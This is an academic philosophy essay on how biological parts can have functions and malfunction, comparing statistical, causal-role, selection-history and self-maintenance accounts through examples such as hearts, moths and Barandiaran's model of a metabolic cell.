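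This answers the charge of contradiction. Conley also shows why it can be useful to say that a broken part has a function. If a patient's heart needs medication to pump efficiently, his whole circulation needs medication to work efficiently, and the original analysis of the circulatory system explains why.

But somebody still has to choose the privileged ability, and Conley deliberately leaves open how, listing statistics, evolutionary history, designers' intentions and human attitudes among the options. The choice of conditions matters too, because an ostrich could perhaps fly if its wings were much larger and its body much lighter, and if we list those conditions, its wings start to look dysfunctional. Conley accepts that such choices are "merely pragmatic" if Cummins's definition is all there is to having a function. So the causal-role account is compatible with malfunction, but the standard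 has to come from outside the account.

### Davies's case against norms of nature

Davies would rather do without the standard. He agrees that Cummins's approach can't accommodate malfunction, as Glenn Parsons explains in another review of *Norms of Nature*, but he thinks our intuitions about malfunction are misleading. He claims that biology needs only functions of Cummins's kind, which he calls systemic functions.

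*The Nature of Natural Norms* (Davies 2000) argues that selected functions are systemic capacity functions. Part of the argument is that biologists have to find out that hearts pump, and what this does for the body, before they can say that selection favoured hearts for pumping. Davies also argues that accounts of selection are about systemic functions. If we treat a whole population as a system with a capacity to evolve, then a trait that helped its bearers to reproduce contributed to that capacity.

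Biologists often use systemic functions. Davini cites philosophers who say that functional claims in biochemistry and much of neuroscience often make no reference to evolution. Ecologists ascribe functions to groups of organisms within a local community, even though such communities can't have been selected in the usual way because they don't have offspring that resemble them. But most philosophers who cite these examples conclude that different branches of biology need different notions of function. Even Millikan, in *Biofunctions*, treats Cummins's notion as apparently useful alongside her own. The examples show that biologists can often do without selected functions, but Davies needs a stronger conclusion.

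He also argues that naturalists, who want to explain everything by the kinds of facts that science studies, should be suspicious of norms in nature, and he asks what causal properties of our history could produce them. Parsons calls this a non sequitur, because if having a function simply *is* having a certain history, it makes no sense to ask how the history produces the function. That seems right about functions, but a selection theorist must still explain why a heart with that history fails to meet a norm when it stops, rather than merely differing from its ancestors.

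Davies denies that hearts are supposed to pump, and he draws on Hume to explain why we think they are. Hume traced our idea of causal necessity to habits of expectation. On Davies's account, we have seen many hearts pump and have some idea of how they fit into the body, so we expect the next one to pump and mistake that expectation for a demand on the heart. Parsons complains that Davies hardly develops this account. One difficulty is that a doctor in a heart failure clinic expects her next patient's heart to pump badly, yet still says it is malfunctioning when it does. Davies could reply that she has expectations about hearts in general, but then he too has to say which hearts to group together.

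### Where "supposed to" comes from

Davies has another argument against the concept of what an organ is supposed to do. He presented it at a 2006 workshop, whose abstracts the Konrad Lorenz Institute published, and then in a chapter of the 2009 collection *Functions in biological and artificial worlds*. He accuses his opponents of "conceptual conservatism", which means trying to save a concept because it strikes them as important. He argues that this concept descends from a largely theological picture of the world that we now regard as false or unpromising, and that human psychology disposes us to apply it too generously. He concludes that trying to save the concept holds back the growth of knowledge.

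A dubious origin doesn't discredit a concept by itself. People named malaria ("bad air") after a false theory of its cause, but the disease is real. Davies still uses the word "function", which came from the holding of public offices. The history is also open to question, since Aristotle ascribed purposes to organs without supposing that anybody had designed them.

The origin of a belief matters more when we have no other evidence for it. If a man is certain his neighbour stole his bicycle, then remembers that he got the idea from a dream, his certainty is no longer evidence of the theft, though the neighbour may still be guilty. Similarly, if Davies is right about where our sense of "supposed to" comes from, the strong impression that a stopped heart has gone wrong is weak evidence that it has. This would matter because many philosophers reject theories of function for failing to preserve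 that impression. But it would not refute a theory that bases a standard on facts about selection or self-maintenance and is defended on other grounds.

The claim that people attribute purposes too generously is similarly limited. People who see purposes everywhere are wrong about clouds but right about staplers, and as Franssen objects, artefacts clearly can malfunction. Whether the habit misleads us about hearts depends on whether hearts are relevantly more like clouds or more like staplers, which is what the two sides disagree about.

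### Doing without malfunction

If biologists needed the concept of malfunction to do their work, that would be a good reason to keep it, whatever its origins. Conley gives several examples where biology seems to need it: researchers disable a gene to find out what it does, backup systems have the function of taking over when the main system fails, and cells have machinery for repairing errors.

A deflationist can redescribe many of these cases. Disabling a gene lets researchers compare animals in which it is active with animals in which it isn't. Repair machinery replaces a stretch of DNA that doesn't match the strand it was copied from. The backup system is a little harder to redescribe, because a main system can stop without anything being wrong. Conley mentions that a stomach may stop digesting because of strenuous exercise or because of poison, and that only the poisoned stomach is dysfunctional.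 A deflationist can say instead that the first stomach starts again when the person rests, and the second only when the poison has gone. This leaves out the claim that the poisoned stomach is doing something wrong, but it's hard to think of an experiment whose result would depend on that claim. Biologists would lose a convenient word and have to spell out each time which comparison they meant.

Medicine may lose more by following Davies. A doctor who accepted his view could still warn the child's parents about heart failure, and they would still have good reason to want treatment. But she couldn't say that biology alone makes the heart defective. This would matter mainly when a condition is harmless, or when people disagree about whether it is. She could no longer tell the short-sighted man who is glad to have missed the infantry that something is wrong with his eyes regardless of what he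 thinks. On the other hand, nobody could cite typical reproductive function to show that homosexuality is a disease, which Boorse's theory implies it is, so some patients might be better off without the concept of a biological defect.

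## Standards drawn from selection history

A stopped heart has the same ancestry as a working one, and on the selected-effects account this is enough to give both the function of pumping. Earlier hearts pumped, their pumping helped their owners survive and reproduce, and today's hearts exist partly as a result. Those earlier hearts are a better basis for the standard than the hearts of other people alive today, because the present heart wouldn't exist without the earlier ones.

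Cummins denies that pumping explains why anyone has a heart. In his view, an organism's genes explain that, and chance mutations explain the genes. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, replies that nothing has a single cause. If natural selection favoured hearts for pumping, pumping must have determined whether at least some ancestors survived or reproduced. Pumping is therefore one reason their descendants have hearts, or exist at all.

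### From Wright's formula to selected effects

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Wright gave the first developed philosophical defence of this kind of theory in the 1970s. He proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. He meant this to cover staplers as well as hearts and to be acceptable to both creationists and Darwinians, so he left open whether X is there because of what it does, did or will do.

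The first half of Wright's formula wrongly implies that pumping isn't the function of a stopped heart, because a stopped heart doesn't pump. The second half counts too many effects as functions. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, he is still holding on because holding on lets electricity run through him. By Wright's formula, letting electricity run through him is the function of his grip. Wright conceded the point in 2010 and added a requirement that the effect be a "virtue", which for a product of natural selection means an adaptive effect.

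It is debatable whether Wright's analysis looks to the past at all. Millikan denies that her analysis overlaps with his. She reads him as allowing that a heart can be there now because it is true *now* that hearts pump, and objects that he never explains how a truth about the present could cause something else in the present. In her own analysis, "because" refers to ordinary causes in the past.

In Millikan's rough definition, a thing has F as a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that did F partly because of the features it copies, and if it exists because they did F. She accounts for tools by allowing a thing to also derive a function from whatever produced it. Millikan points out that the rough definition is too broad because it also fits each stage of any cycle, such as clouds leading to rain and rain leading to more clouds. She therefore requires that the lineage survived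 because the things with the trait had the effect and their rivals without the trait did not, which excludes clouds because they have no such rivals.

The same requirement separates pumping from thumping, which neither typicality nor Cummins's definition could do on its own. Animals whose hearts pumped better left more descendants, but a louder heartbeat alone gave no such advantage. Thumping spread because it came with pumping, so selection favoured hearts *for* pumping only. Doctors with stethoscopes find the sound useful, but that use began far too late to explain why anyone has a heart.

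Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends a similar theory of biological functions. On her definition, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an organ's proper function is to do what organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for that organ. This definition doesn't require the present organ to do anything, so it avoids Wright's difficulty with the stopped heart.

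Neander and Millikan disagree about the purpose of defining "function" as "selected effect". Critics had objected that "function" can't *mean* "selected effect", because William Harvey discovered the heart's function without having heard of natural selection. Millikan answers that she isn't analysing anybody's concept. Harvey could identify a function before anyone knew what functions are, just as people could identify water before they knew that it was H₂O. Neander thinks the defence shouldn't rest on rejecting conceptual analysis. She appeals to what biologists mean by "function", as their background theories make it precise. If she is right, a biologist who calls a heart defective is already talking about its ancestry. On Millikan's approach, biologists needn't mean this, and the definition has to be judged by what it explains.

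Selection history also gives a reason to judge canaries' and ostriches' wings by different standards. In a 2012 proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander and Alex Rosenberg start with a lineage of traits linked by inheritance and divide it wherever selection for a given effect starts or stops. Selection for flight stopped somewhere among the ancestors of flightless birds, so their wings no longer have the function of flying. A canary's broken wing still has that function, because the divisions don't depend on whether a wing works.

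Several philosophers accordingly tie functions to *recent* selection. Selection can continue after everyone has a trait, by weeding out harmful new mutations. It stops only when there is no variation, and the trait would then seem to lose its function. For that case, Peter Schwartz suggested in 1999 that a trait keeps its function as long as it remains useful. This is a sensible repair, but it makes function depend on current usefulness as well as past selection.

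### "Normal" without averages

A mouse runs away from a cat, but not when the mouse is underwater or has just swallowed cyanide. Philosophers who describe what a mouse's behaviour is for therefore tend to add "under normal conditions". Millikan argues that this can mean neither the average conditions for mice nor the best ones. If someone threw every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of space, and Amos would explode under them. The best conditions for mice would include a world without cats and, if Amos were diabetic, somebody to give him insulin.

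She answers that normal conditions are, roughly, those mice were in when their behaviour helped them survive. In her 1984 book she wrote "Normal" with a capital letter to mark this sense. A Normal condition is one we have to mention when describing how a thing performs its function properly. The word has nothing to do with frequency. Sperm Normally fertilize eggs, although hardly any do, and a typical mating display may attract no mate.

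A standard drawn from selection history helps with the toxin that weakened 1,000 hearts. Average output fell when everyone drank the contaminated water, but the history of selection did not change, so the poisoned hearts fall short of the same standard as before. Hausman's account needed a reason to include clean water in its benchmark environment after clean water had become rare. The selected-effects account has one, because selection favoured hearts while bodies were free of the toxin.

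Selection history is less helpful for deciding how *much* a heart should pump. Our ancestors' hearts varied in strength, and 3.5 litres a minute may have been plenty for one who gathered shellfish and too little for one who chased antelope. We could set the standard at the average output of these hearts, or at the lowest output that allowed anyone to raise children. Selection favoured pumping, and perhaps stronger pumping up to a point, but it didn't fix how much is enough for a heart to count as working properly.

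Another question is whether the poisoned hearts malfunction or merely fail. A malfunction has to come from the thing's own condition, and contaminated water is part of the surroundings. Ema Sullivan-Bissett, a philosopher who defends historical theories, reports from her correspondence with Millikan that Millikan came to think malfunction in the strict sense is very rare, if it happens at all. On this view, a part usually fails because conditions aren't Normal. Sullivan-Bissett illustrates the disagreement with a heart that can't pump unaided because radiation disturbed its development. She would call it malfunctioning, whereas for Millikan it is a heart produced under abnormal conditions.

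Sullivan-Bissett's description seems better to me for a theory meant to explain defects. Most damage has an external cause, as when somebody drops a stapler down the stairs. If that were enough to make the failure external, almost nothing could be broken. A thing is malfunctioning if it would still fail after we restored the conditions in which its ancestors worked. For example, a heart affected by a toxin in the water was only failing if it recovers when its owner drinks clean water, but it is malfunctioning if the toxin has scarred it permanently.

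### Does "supposed to" prescribe anything?

For Millikan, "hearts are supposed to pump" puts hearts in a category that comes with a standard, although it can sound like a demand on hearts. She says that "proper" in "proper function" comes from the Latin *proprius*, meaning "one's own", and that she never intended it as a prescriptive or evaluative term. In the glossary of technical terms in her 1984 book, she defines "supposed to" without any evaluative words.

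She does call proper functions normative, but she uses that word for any measure from which things can depart. An average is a norm in this sense, and so is the regularity behind a remark like "it ought to be sunny tomorrow". Proper functions aren't averages or regularities, but they resemble them in that a thing can fail to match them without doing anything blameworthy or even undesirable. For example, a tapeworm's hooks fail to do what they are supposed to do if they can't grip the gut, but this failure is good for the host.

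Millikan's 1989 paper can seem to make a stronger claim, because it calls "defective" a normative notion and asks what puts a defective thing under a norm. Similarity to things that work isn't enough, she argues, since driftwood that looks exactly like an oar isn't an oar. But she is distinguishing defective members of a category from borderline ones, and her account of the difference adds no demand that the defective ones do better. A monograph may be only a borderline case of a book without being a defective book. A deformed heart is fully a heart and does badly as one, because the history that makes it a heart also makes pumping its function.

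Neander argues that biology requires a normative notion of proper function, and that any such notion must be historical. In another 1991 paper, she wrote that a trait may contribute nothing to fitness and still have something it is supposed to do. Both remarks fit a standard that only classifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether such a descriptive standard is *genuinely* normative, on the grounds that it is unclear what genuine normativity requires.

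The selected-effects account provides a standard that traits can meet or fail to meet (formal normativity), with no claim that the standard has authority. Millikan and the deflationist therefore disagree about little, since the deflationist can accept every historical fact she cites. Millikan still has to show that a history of success creates a standard and that a defective heart falls under it, and Davies denies both.

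### Davies's argument that malfunction is impossible

In a paper of 2000, and again in *Norms of Nature*, Davies argued that historical theories can't account for malfunction any better than their rivals can. He takes a selected-effects theorist to accept five conditions for saying that a trait has the function of doing F:

1. Past instances of the trait did F in a certain environment.
2. The trait was heritable.
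3. Doing F helped organisms with the trait to meet the demands of that environment better than organisms without it.
4. As a result, they reproduced at a higher rate over the long term.
5. As a result of that, the organisms, and with them the trait, persisted or spread.

Peppered moths near Manchester are the standard example. Before 1850, pale lichen grew on the tree trunks there and hid pale moths from birds. Industrial soot then killed the lichen and blackened the trunks, and by the end of the century the moths had gone from 99% pale to 99% dark. Davies distinguishes the generic trait type, wing colour, from the selected functional type, which is the successful variant, dark wings. His argument then continues:

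6. In the first four conditions, "the trait" must mean the successful variant, because that is what did F and brought the advantage.
7. It must mean the same in the fifth condition, or the theorist is equivocating, which is to say using one expression in two senses.
8. So the trait that persists, and that has the function, is the successful variant, and a thing belongs to that type only if it has the property that selection favoured.
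9. A part that lacks the property because of a defect, disease or damage doesn't belong to the type.
10. Such a part therefore has no selected function, and a part without a function can't malfunction.

If we apply this to hearts, the type with the function is "hearts that can pump", and a heart that can't pump isn't one of them. The theorist could avoid this result by letting "the trait" mean the generic type throughout, but Davies thinks the theory would then ascribe functions to the wrong things. For example, it would ascribe the function of hiding moths on blackened trunks to pale wings, because they are also an instance of wing colour, even though they didn't help hide moths there.

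The eighth step is the doubtful one. Parsons points out in his review of the book that we can identify a type by the effect that selection favoured without requiring every member to be capable of it. Many hearts must have helped their owners by pumping, but it hardly follows that all did. Franssen, following Neander, makes a related point about what an explanation by selection needs. Suppose 1,000 of our ancestors carried the genes for a good heart, and in ten of them an accident in the womb spoiled it. The genes could still spread because of what the other 990 hearts did. On this account, the first four conditions are about how the trait performs on average, and the ten spoiled hearts are still instances of it.

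I think this refutes the argument as Davies states it, but it leaves a difficult case. The ten spoiled hearts came from good genes, but a heart may instead be defective because its owner carries a mutation. On a strict reading of Neander's definition, such a heart doesn't express the genotype that selection favoured, so it isn't obvious that it inherits the function.

### Hearts that never worked

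Sullivan-Bissett, replying to Davies in 2017, accepts his demand that the theorist shouldn't equivocate. But the five conditions, as she reads them, concern how a part comes to exist. At most they show that a part must *start out* with the successful property in order to belong to the type. Davies adds that it stops belonging once it loses the property, and he gives no argument for this. A heart that pumped for sixty years and then failed can therefore still have the function of pumping. (Not every loss is a malfunction. Adults no longer have the instinct to suckle, but they aren't in the conditions that the instinct was for.)

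If this were the only reply, it would have an odd consequence. Two patients might have identical holes in the septum, one from an injury and one from birth, and only the injured heart would be malfunctioning. Sullivan-Bissett sees that a theory of malfunction that leaves out congenital defects isn't worth much, so she revises the theory to include them. On her account, a part has the function of doing F if it meets two conditions:

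- **Structure.** It has at least one of a certain set of internal structural properties. The set is varied, and some of the properties in it don't enable the part to do F.
- **History.** It is causally descended from at least one earlier part that had a property from the same set, was able to do F, and belonged to a line that selection favoured for doing F.

Neither a historical connection to ancestral hearts nor the structure of a heart is enough alone to make something a heart. My lungs have that connection in a loose sense, because I descend from people who had hearts, but they don't have the structure. An exact copy of a heart that came together by chance would have the structure without the history.

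These conditions define what she calls the historical trait type, which is wider than Davies's successful variant and narrower than his generic type. The successful hearts of the past explain why there are now hearts of this wider type, including some that don't work. "The trait" does change meaning between the fourth and fifth conditions, but she regards this as harmless because the theory now states explicitly which type succeeded and which type exists as a result. She makes the same repair to a weaker historical theory that Davies also attacked. On that theory, a trait must have contributed to its ancestors' fitness but need not have competed against any alternative.

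### One gene and a hole in the heart

Sullivan-Bissett suggests specifying the structural condition in terms of gene expression, the process by which cells use the information in a gene to make a product such as a protein. A part counts as a heart if the gene expression that produced it departs from the development of ancestral hearts that pumped only within an appropriate range. Development can therefore produce a working heart, a defective heart, or something too disordered to be a heart, which Millikan calls a "glob" of misplaced organic matter.

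Her example is Holt-Oram syndrome, which affects about one in 100,000 people. A mutation in a single gene, TBX5, causes their deformed upper limbs and heart defects. Cells normally use this gene to make a protein that switches on other genes needed for the heart and upper limbs. Most of the mutations prevent cells from making this protein. With less TBX5 activity, the septum often fails to form properly, which can leave a hole like the one in the child's heart.

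Here only one gene has gone wrong, and the result is much closer to a working heart than to a glob. It still pumps, though less effectively. Sullivan-Bissett concludes that it falls within the range and is a malfunctioning heart.

The verdict is surely right, but the case is easier than it looks, because a heart that pumps badly still has some ability to pump, so even Davies might count it as a member of the successful type. The child's septum is a better test because it has never done its job. Sullivan-Bissett's account can still count it as a septum, since it developed in much the same way as the septa of the child's ancestors, and those septa kept the two streams of blood apart.

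The moths are also less of a problem for her than they might seem. A pale moth on a sooty trunk has wings built by a slightly different version of the genes behind its neighbours' dark wings, just as the child's heart may have been built with a faulty TBX5. But pale wings, unlike septa with holes in them, have their own history of success, so we need not call them malfunctioning dark wings. Selection favoured them because they hid moths on lichen, and they fail now because the trunks have changed colour.

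The limits of the appropriate range remain unclear. Counting faulty genes won't settle them, since a single fault early in development could leave no heart at all, while a dozen small ones might do little harm. Sullivan-Bissett also describes the range as whatever we could consider a "reasonable attempt" at producing a heart. She grants that this is a metaphor, because natural selection doesn't attempt anything. She says the width of the range depends on which physical features selection favours, and that we can't know this before doing the biology.

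But selection favoured hearts without holes. Facts about selection might separate structures that pump well from those that don't, but it is much harder to see how they could separate a defective heart from a glob, since selection favoured neither. If we draw that line by asking how close the thing comes to pumping, we are back to classifying hearts by what they can do. If we draw it by overall resemblance, we face Millikan's complaint about the driftwood. Millikan calls it absurd to ask exactly which properties a broken can opener must share with a working one.

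Sullivan-Bissett can reply that Millikan herself needs something of the kind, since her 1984 book requires malformed members of a category to be "in some respects like" the others. She also notes that every theory of function has borderline cases. That is fair, and a blurred boundary wouldn't matter much if we knew what it separated. Carolyn Price, another defender of historical theories, holds that two parts belong to the same type if the same mechanisms produced them in more or less the same way, which seems to me a better principle. "More or less" is still vague, but it concerns how far one process resembles another. Biologists can study that without first deciding what counts as a good heart, and the answer is clear for the child's heart.

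### Why should past success set a standard?

Even if Davies is wrong about which hearts belong to the type, the selection theorist still has to answer his other question of how a history could produce a norm. Sullivan-Bissett leaves that question aside. She wants to show that historical theories don't defeat themselves, and she doesn't expect to satisfy someone who thinks there is no such thing as malfunction. She assumes that parts acquire norms of performance through their connection with successful ancestors, which is what Davies doubts.

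The question has some force even for people who like the theory. The pebbles on an exposed beach are there because they are hard; the sea has ground the soft ones into sand. If one crumbles, it has lost the property that explains its presence, yet nobody would say that it has malfunctioned. Millikan can answer that pebbles don't copy one another, so they have no ancestors whose success they could inherit. That is a real difference between pebbles and hearts, but it isn't obvious why copying should turn an explanation of why something is there into a standard for what it should do.

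Some philosophers would drop the copying requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Justin Garson's proposal that selection can consist in some things lasting longer than others, as when the brain keeps some connections and loses the rest. This would give functions to parts of the brain shaped by learning, but anyone who accepts it needs another reason to exclude the pebbles.

Millikan's broad use of "norm" allows a quick answer to Davies, which is that selection history defines a measure, "does what the ancestors did that kept the lineage going", and a heart can depart from it. This answer is too easy, because "as hard as the pebbles that survived" and "beats as fast as my grandfather's heart" are also measures, and a deflationist has no reason to deny that such measures exist. A fuller answer must explain why the first measure, unlike the other two, deserves to be called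 a function.

Millikan's best answer, I think, is that her measure explains things that the others don't. She says she was looking for what organs, tools, customs, words and animal signals have in common, and was struck by how many of the things that people credit with purposes have a history of selection. The valves and chambers of a heart, unlike the parts of a pebble, fit together in a way that would be an astonishing coincidence if earlier hearts hadn't survived by pumping. The heart would also have this ancestry whatever anyone was interested in, so the standard doesn't depend on an onlooker's choice.

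That seems enough to give the heart a standard of its own, in the modest sense that *proprius* suggests. It doesn't justify the feeling that the heart has *got something wrong*, which Davies attributes to habit and an outdated theology. A deflationist can accept the whole explanation of why hearts exist, and also that a heart with a hole lacks an effect that helped to produce hearts. Millikan would call this a failure to perform a proper function. Given how she defines the term, it is hard to find anything more that she asserts and the deflationist denies.

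### A duplicate with no history

If ancestry sets the standard, something without ancestors can't fall short of it. Millikan imagines scattered molecules accidentally forming an exact double of you. In Donald Davidson's well-known version, lightning strikes a swamp and turns a dead tree into a replica of a man. Millikan's double has a heart that beats like yours and eyes that guide it around the furniture. But pumping isn't the heart's function, and seeing isn't the eyes' function, because the double resembles you by chance and wasn't copied from anything. None of its parts could be defective, and Millikan accepts that it "falls under no norms".

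Many people take this as a refutation. Millikan's reply, which she calls brazen, is that the double's heart is like fool's gold, which people who understand the word "gold" can still mistake for gold. Nothing remotely as complex as the double has ever existed without the right kind of history, so in our world such complexity is a reliable sign of function, as red litmus paper is a sign of acid. But acidity doesn't consist in turning litmus red, and she thinks that having a function likewise doesn't consist in the features by which we recognise one. A theory of what functions actually are needn't fit every case we can imagine, just as chemists needn't worry about a possible world in which water isn't H₂O.

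This is a good defence of the method, but the comparison with gold isn't perfect. A chemist can tell fool's gold from gold, whereas no examination could distinguish the double's heart from yours. If a valve tears in both hearts, both bodies will run short of oxygen, and the same operation will save them. A surgeon who used "malfunction" in Millikan's sense would have to ask about the double's origins before applying the word, although she could operate without knowing them.

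If the double had a daughter, her heart would be a copy of one that pumped, and she would exist partly because it pumped. By Millikan's rough definition, her heart would have the function of pumping, which her father's lacked. If the trait must also have beaten some rival, hearts like hers would have the function only after that had happened. The same applies to any new trait in an ordinary species. The first animal with a useful mutation benefits from it, but the trait has no function until descendants have inherited it because of that benefit.

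A defender of the selection-history account can accept all this, since the account is about why things are there, and the double and the first mutant are there by luck. But the defender must then give up the idea that a torn valve is a malfunction in every creature whose life depends on the valve. Anyone who wants to keep that idea has to find the standard in the living body as it is now, because the double has no selection history to set one.

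## Standards drawn from an organism's self-maintenance

Millikan's accidental double depends on its heart as much as anyone does, yet on her account that heart has no function. Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, think this shows what is wrong with basing functions on selection history. The double and its original are causally identical, so if only the original's heart has a function, functions are epiphenomenal, meaning that having one makes no difference to what happens in a body. Barandiaran makes the same objection to Boorse's statistical account.

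Selection theorists can reply that many real properties depend on the past. A forged banknote may be physically identical to a genuine one and still be a forgery because of who printed it. Christensen and Bickhard accept citing distant causes to explain a present body, but they object to saying that a function *consists* in having a certain history. They admit that this will trouble only people who think functions should be causal properties.

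They also accuse selection theories of inconsistency, but their argument isn't persuasive. They say that selection favours a mutation only if it is useful, and that calling it useful already means calling it good in some way, so the theory seems to need a standard before selection can begin. But selection requires only that animals with the mutation leave more descendants, and we can say that without calling the mutation good.

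Organizational accounts do better at explaining how much a failure matters. A primate whose heart stops will die. A slightly short-sighted one may find less fruit, or it may get by well enough by listening more carefully and watching how its group reacts to predators. On the selected-effects account, both the heart and the eyes fail to do what selection favoured them for, and nothing in the account makes one failure worse than the other. To rank them, we have to look at what else in the animal depends on each part, and organizational accounts start from those dependencies.

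### How an organism keeps itself going

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, use a candle flame as a simple example of self-maintenance. The flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporises the wax and draws in oxygen, all of which keep it burning. They call this kind of causal circle closure. A rock lacks closure. Christensen and Bickhard point out that it holds together without doing any work, so splitting it gives two smaller rocks, while splitting a cell at an arbitrary point usually kills it.

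The parts of a flame have no functions, according to Mossio and colleagues, because they all contribute to the same single pattern. An organism makes many different structures that help to maintain it in different ways. A part has a function if it meets three conditions:

1. It contributes to maintaining the organization of a system.
2. That organization produces and maintains the part.
3. The system makes other parts that contribute in different ways.

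The heart meets all three conditions, since it moves nutrients and waste around the body and the body keeps the heart alive. Oxygen fails the second condition because the body doesn't make it, so oxygen is useful to the body but has no function there.

This lets us apply Wright's formula without appealing to ancestors. My heart is here today partly because it pumped yesterday; if it hadn't, it would have died with the rest of my body. The same is true of the double's heart after its first day, and a new mutation can have a function in the first animal that carries it. Calf muscles help push blood back up the legs, which is why passengers who sit still on long flights can get clots. Christensen and Bickhard think a selection theorist would struggle to say whether moving blood is a function of the calf, but on this account it is enough that the circulation depends on it.

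Mossio and colleagues allow that the sound of the heart could have a "secondary function" in a way of life that includes doctors, if diagnosis helps keep the patient alive. They call pumping the primary function because it belongs to the most basic way a human body can maintain itself, but they concede that what counts as most basic depends on the context.

Reproductive organs are a harder case. A neutered cat maintains itself very well, so its ovaries can't have contributed much to that. Mossio and colleagues accept that such organs have no function in relation to the individual animal. They suggest that the organs help to maintain a larger system of successive generations, but admitted in 2009 that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems.

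### Two levels of norms

Malfunction raises a familiar difficulty for Mossio and colleagues. They describe a dysfunctional part as one that the system produces but that fails to contribute to the system's maintenance, yet they also make contributing a condition for having a function. They avoid the contradiction by assigning functions to types of part within a class of systems, and so they face Kingma's question about how to choose the class.

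Malfunctions also come in degrees, and it is unclear how a standard based on self-maintenance could account for this. If a heart only has to keep its owner alive, every heart in a living person meets the standard, including a diseased one.

The same authors later dealt with this by adding a second level of norms. On the revised account, a malfunctioning part still helps to maintain the body but doesn't respond properly when a regulatory system signals it to change. Their example is a coronary artery that is wide enough while the body is at rest. When danger appears, the nervous system speeds up the heart, and the artery can't widen enough for the extra blood flow. In *Normas naturales y funciones biológicas*, Saborido (2013) argues that the second level is necessary because a part either has a function or lacks it, whereas malfunctions range from slight inconveniences to fatal failures. He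 concludes that malfunction must involve a different kind of norm.

Barandiaran objects that this leaves out obvious malfunctions. If the artery stiffens so badly that it carries too little blood even at rest, it still isn't malfunctioning on this account, because no regulator has signalled for a change. Nor is a nervous system that never reacts to danger, unless some higher regulator has signalled it to react. He blames the assumptions that contributing to survival is all or nothing and that regulation works by switching between separate states such as rest and stress. Hearts are rarely fully in either state, and nerves and hormones constantly adjust them. If the basic contribution can be better or worse, one level of norms is enough.

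### Barandiaran's model

His own account starts with an imaginary cell containing three kinds of molecule that make one another:

- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste and M is the material of the membrane that holds the cell together. Suppose the cell starts with 100 molecules of A. They turn into 100 of B, which turn into 100 of C, producing 100 molecules of waste and 100 of membrane material. The 100 of C then react with 100 molecules of food, and the cell finishes the round with 200 of A. If only 60 molecules of food get in, it finishes with 120 of A, and 40 of C are left with no food to react with.

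The membrane decays, so B has to produce M quickly enough to replace what is lost. The membrane has to admit food slowly enough that the cell doesn't burst and quickly enough that the cycle doesn't run down. Each part therefore depends on the others working at certain rates. Barandiaran calls this dependence dynamic presupposition. A part's function is to work in the way the others presuppose.

He then plots the amount of A in the cell against the supply of food, using a model he developed with Matthew Egbert in 2014. If the food supply stays below about 4 units, A always falls to zero and the cell dies. Above that, the outcome depends on how much A the cell already has. A cell with a reasonable amount settles at a stable level, but a very lean cell dies even with a food supply of 7. The possible states of the cell fall into three regions:

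- **Viable:** the cell will survive if the food supply stays as it is.
- **Precarious:** the cell is alive but will die unless the supply increases fast enough.
- **Terminal:** the cell is alive, but no increase can save it.

For each point in the precarious region, the "normative field" gives the smallest steady change that would prevent death. Barandiaran uses a rate of change because a hungry animal doesn't need to eat everything at once. If the norm were to get enough food before it is too late, nothing could count as going wrong until the last moment when the animal could be saved.

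For example, an animal might burn 10 units of energy a day, eat 4 and draw the other 6 from a store of 18. If nothing changes, it will die in three days. If its intake rises steadily by 1 unit a day, it will be eating enough after six days. The shortfall over those six days averages 3 units a day, which adds up to 18, the whole store. So at this point the normative field requires a rise of 1 unit a day. An animal with 36 units in store would need a rise of only 0.5 units a day, and one with 9 would need a rise of 2.

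Barandiaran uses "dysfunction" as his general term and distinguishes three kinds, which the same animal can illustrate:

| Daily intake | When the store runs out | Barandiaran's term |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 unit a day | Just as intake becomes sufficient | Functioning |
| Rises by 0.5 units a day | After about 3.5 days | Subfunction |
| Falls by 0.5 units a day | After about 2.7 days | Malfunction |
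| Stays at 4 units | After 3 days | Nonfunction |

Subfunction is a change in the right direction that is too slow. Malfunction, in the narrow sense used here, is a change in the wrong direction or one unrelated to what the animal needs, as when food intake goes up and down at random. Nonfunction is a failure to act when action is necessary, so there is nothing wrong with a well-fed animal that isn't eating.

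### How much is enough?

The model deals well with the case of the toxin that weakened every heart in the sample. If a man's body needs 3.5 litres of blood a minute to keep going and his heart pumps only 3, the heart is subfunctioning, however many of his neighbours have the same condition. Selection history does not determine how much a heart should pump, but on this model the amount depends on what the rest of the body requires.

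But the requirement is low. If the man's heart pumps 3.6 litres, he survives but can't climb the stairs. He is still in the viable region, where the normative field sets no requirement. A child with a small hole in the heart may also live to ninety without trouble, and then it is hard to see what norm the septum has violated.

Barandiaran suggests that some illnesses are better understood as shrinking the range of states in which the organism can survive. Christensen and Bickhard describe a milder dysfunction as one that leaves an animal able to survive fewer circumstances. That fits the man who can't climb stairs, since he couldn't escape a fire. But a range can only shrink compared with a larger one, and the child born with a hole never had a larger one. We would have to compare the child with other children or the child's ancestors.

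A similar problem arises when one part makes up for another. If one kidney is damaged, the other can do the work of both, so the blood stays clean. Barandiaran replies that the extra work gradually scars the healthy kidney, and that this later damage shows something was wrong all along. This is a good answer when the scarring occurs, but many people who donate a kidney stay well with the remaining one. He adds that the body's layout, with blood vessels and a ureter for each kidney, also presupposes two. That is evidence of how human bodies usually grow, not of what a particular body needs to survive.

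The model must also let us identify the part at fault. If a cell isn't getting enough food, its membrane may be absorbing too little or it may be swimming too slowly towards the food. Barandiaran proposes varying each part in the model, within the limits of what it can physically do, to find out which change would restore the supply. If the membrane is already absorbing as much as it can, the swimming is at fault. But a heart that can pump only 3 litres a minute is also doing as much as it can, so by this test we might have to blame the man's legs for using too much oxygen. To blame the heart, we need to know what a healthy heart could do, and we can't learn that from his body as it is now.

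### From "will die unless" to "is supposed to"

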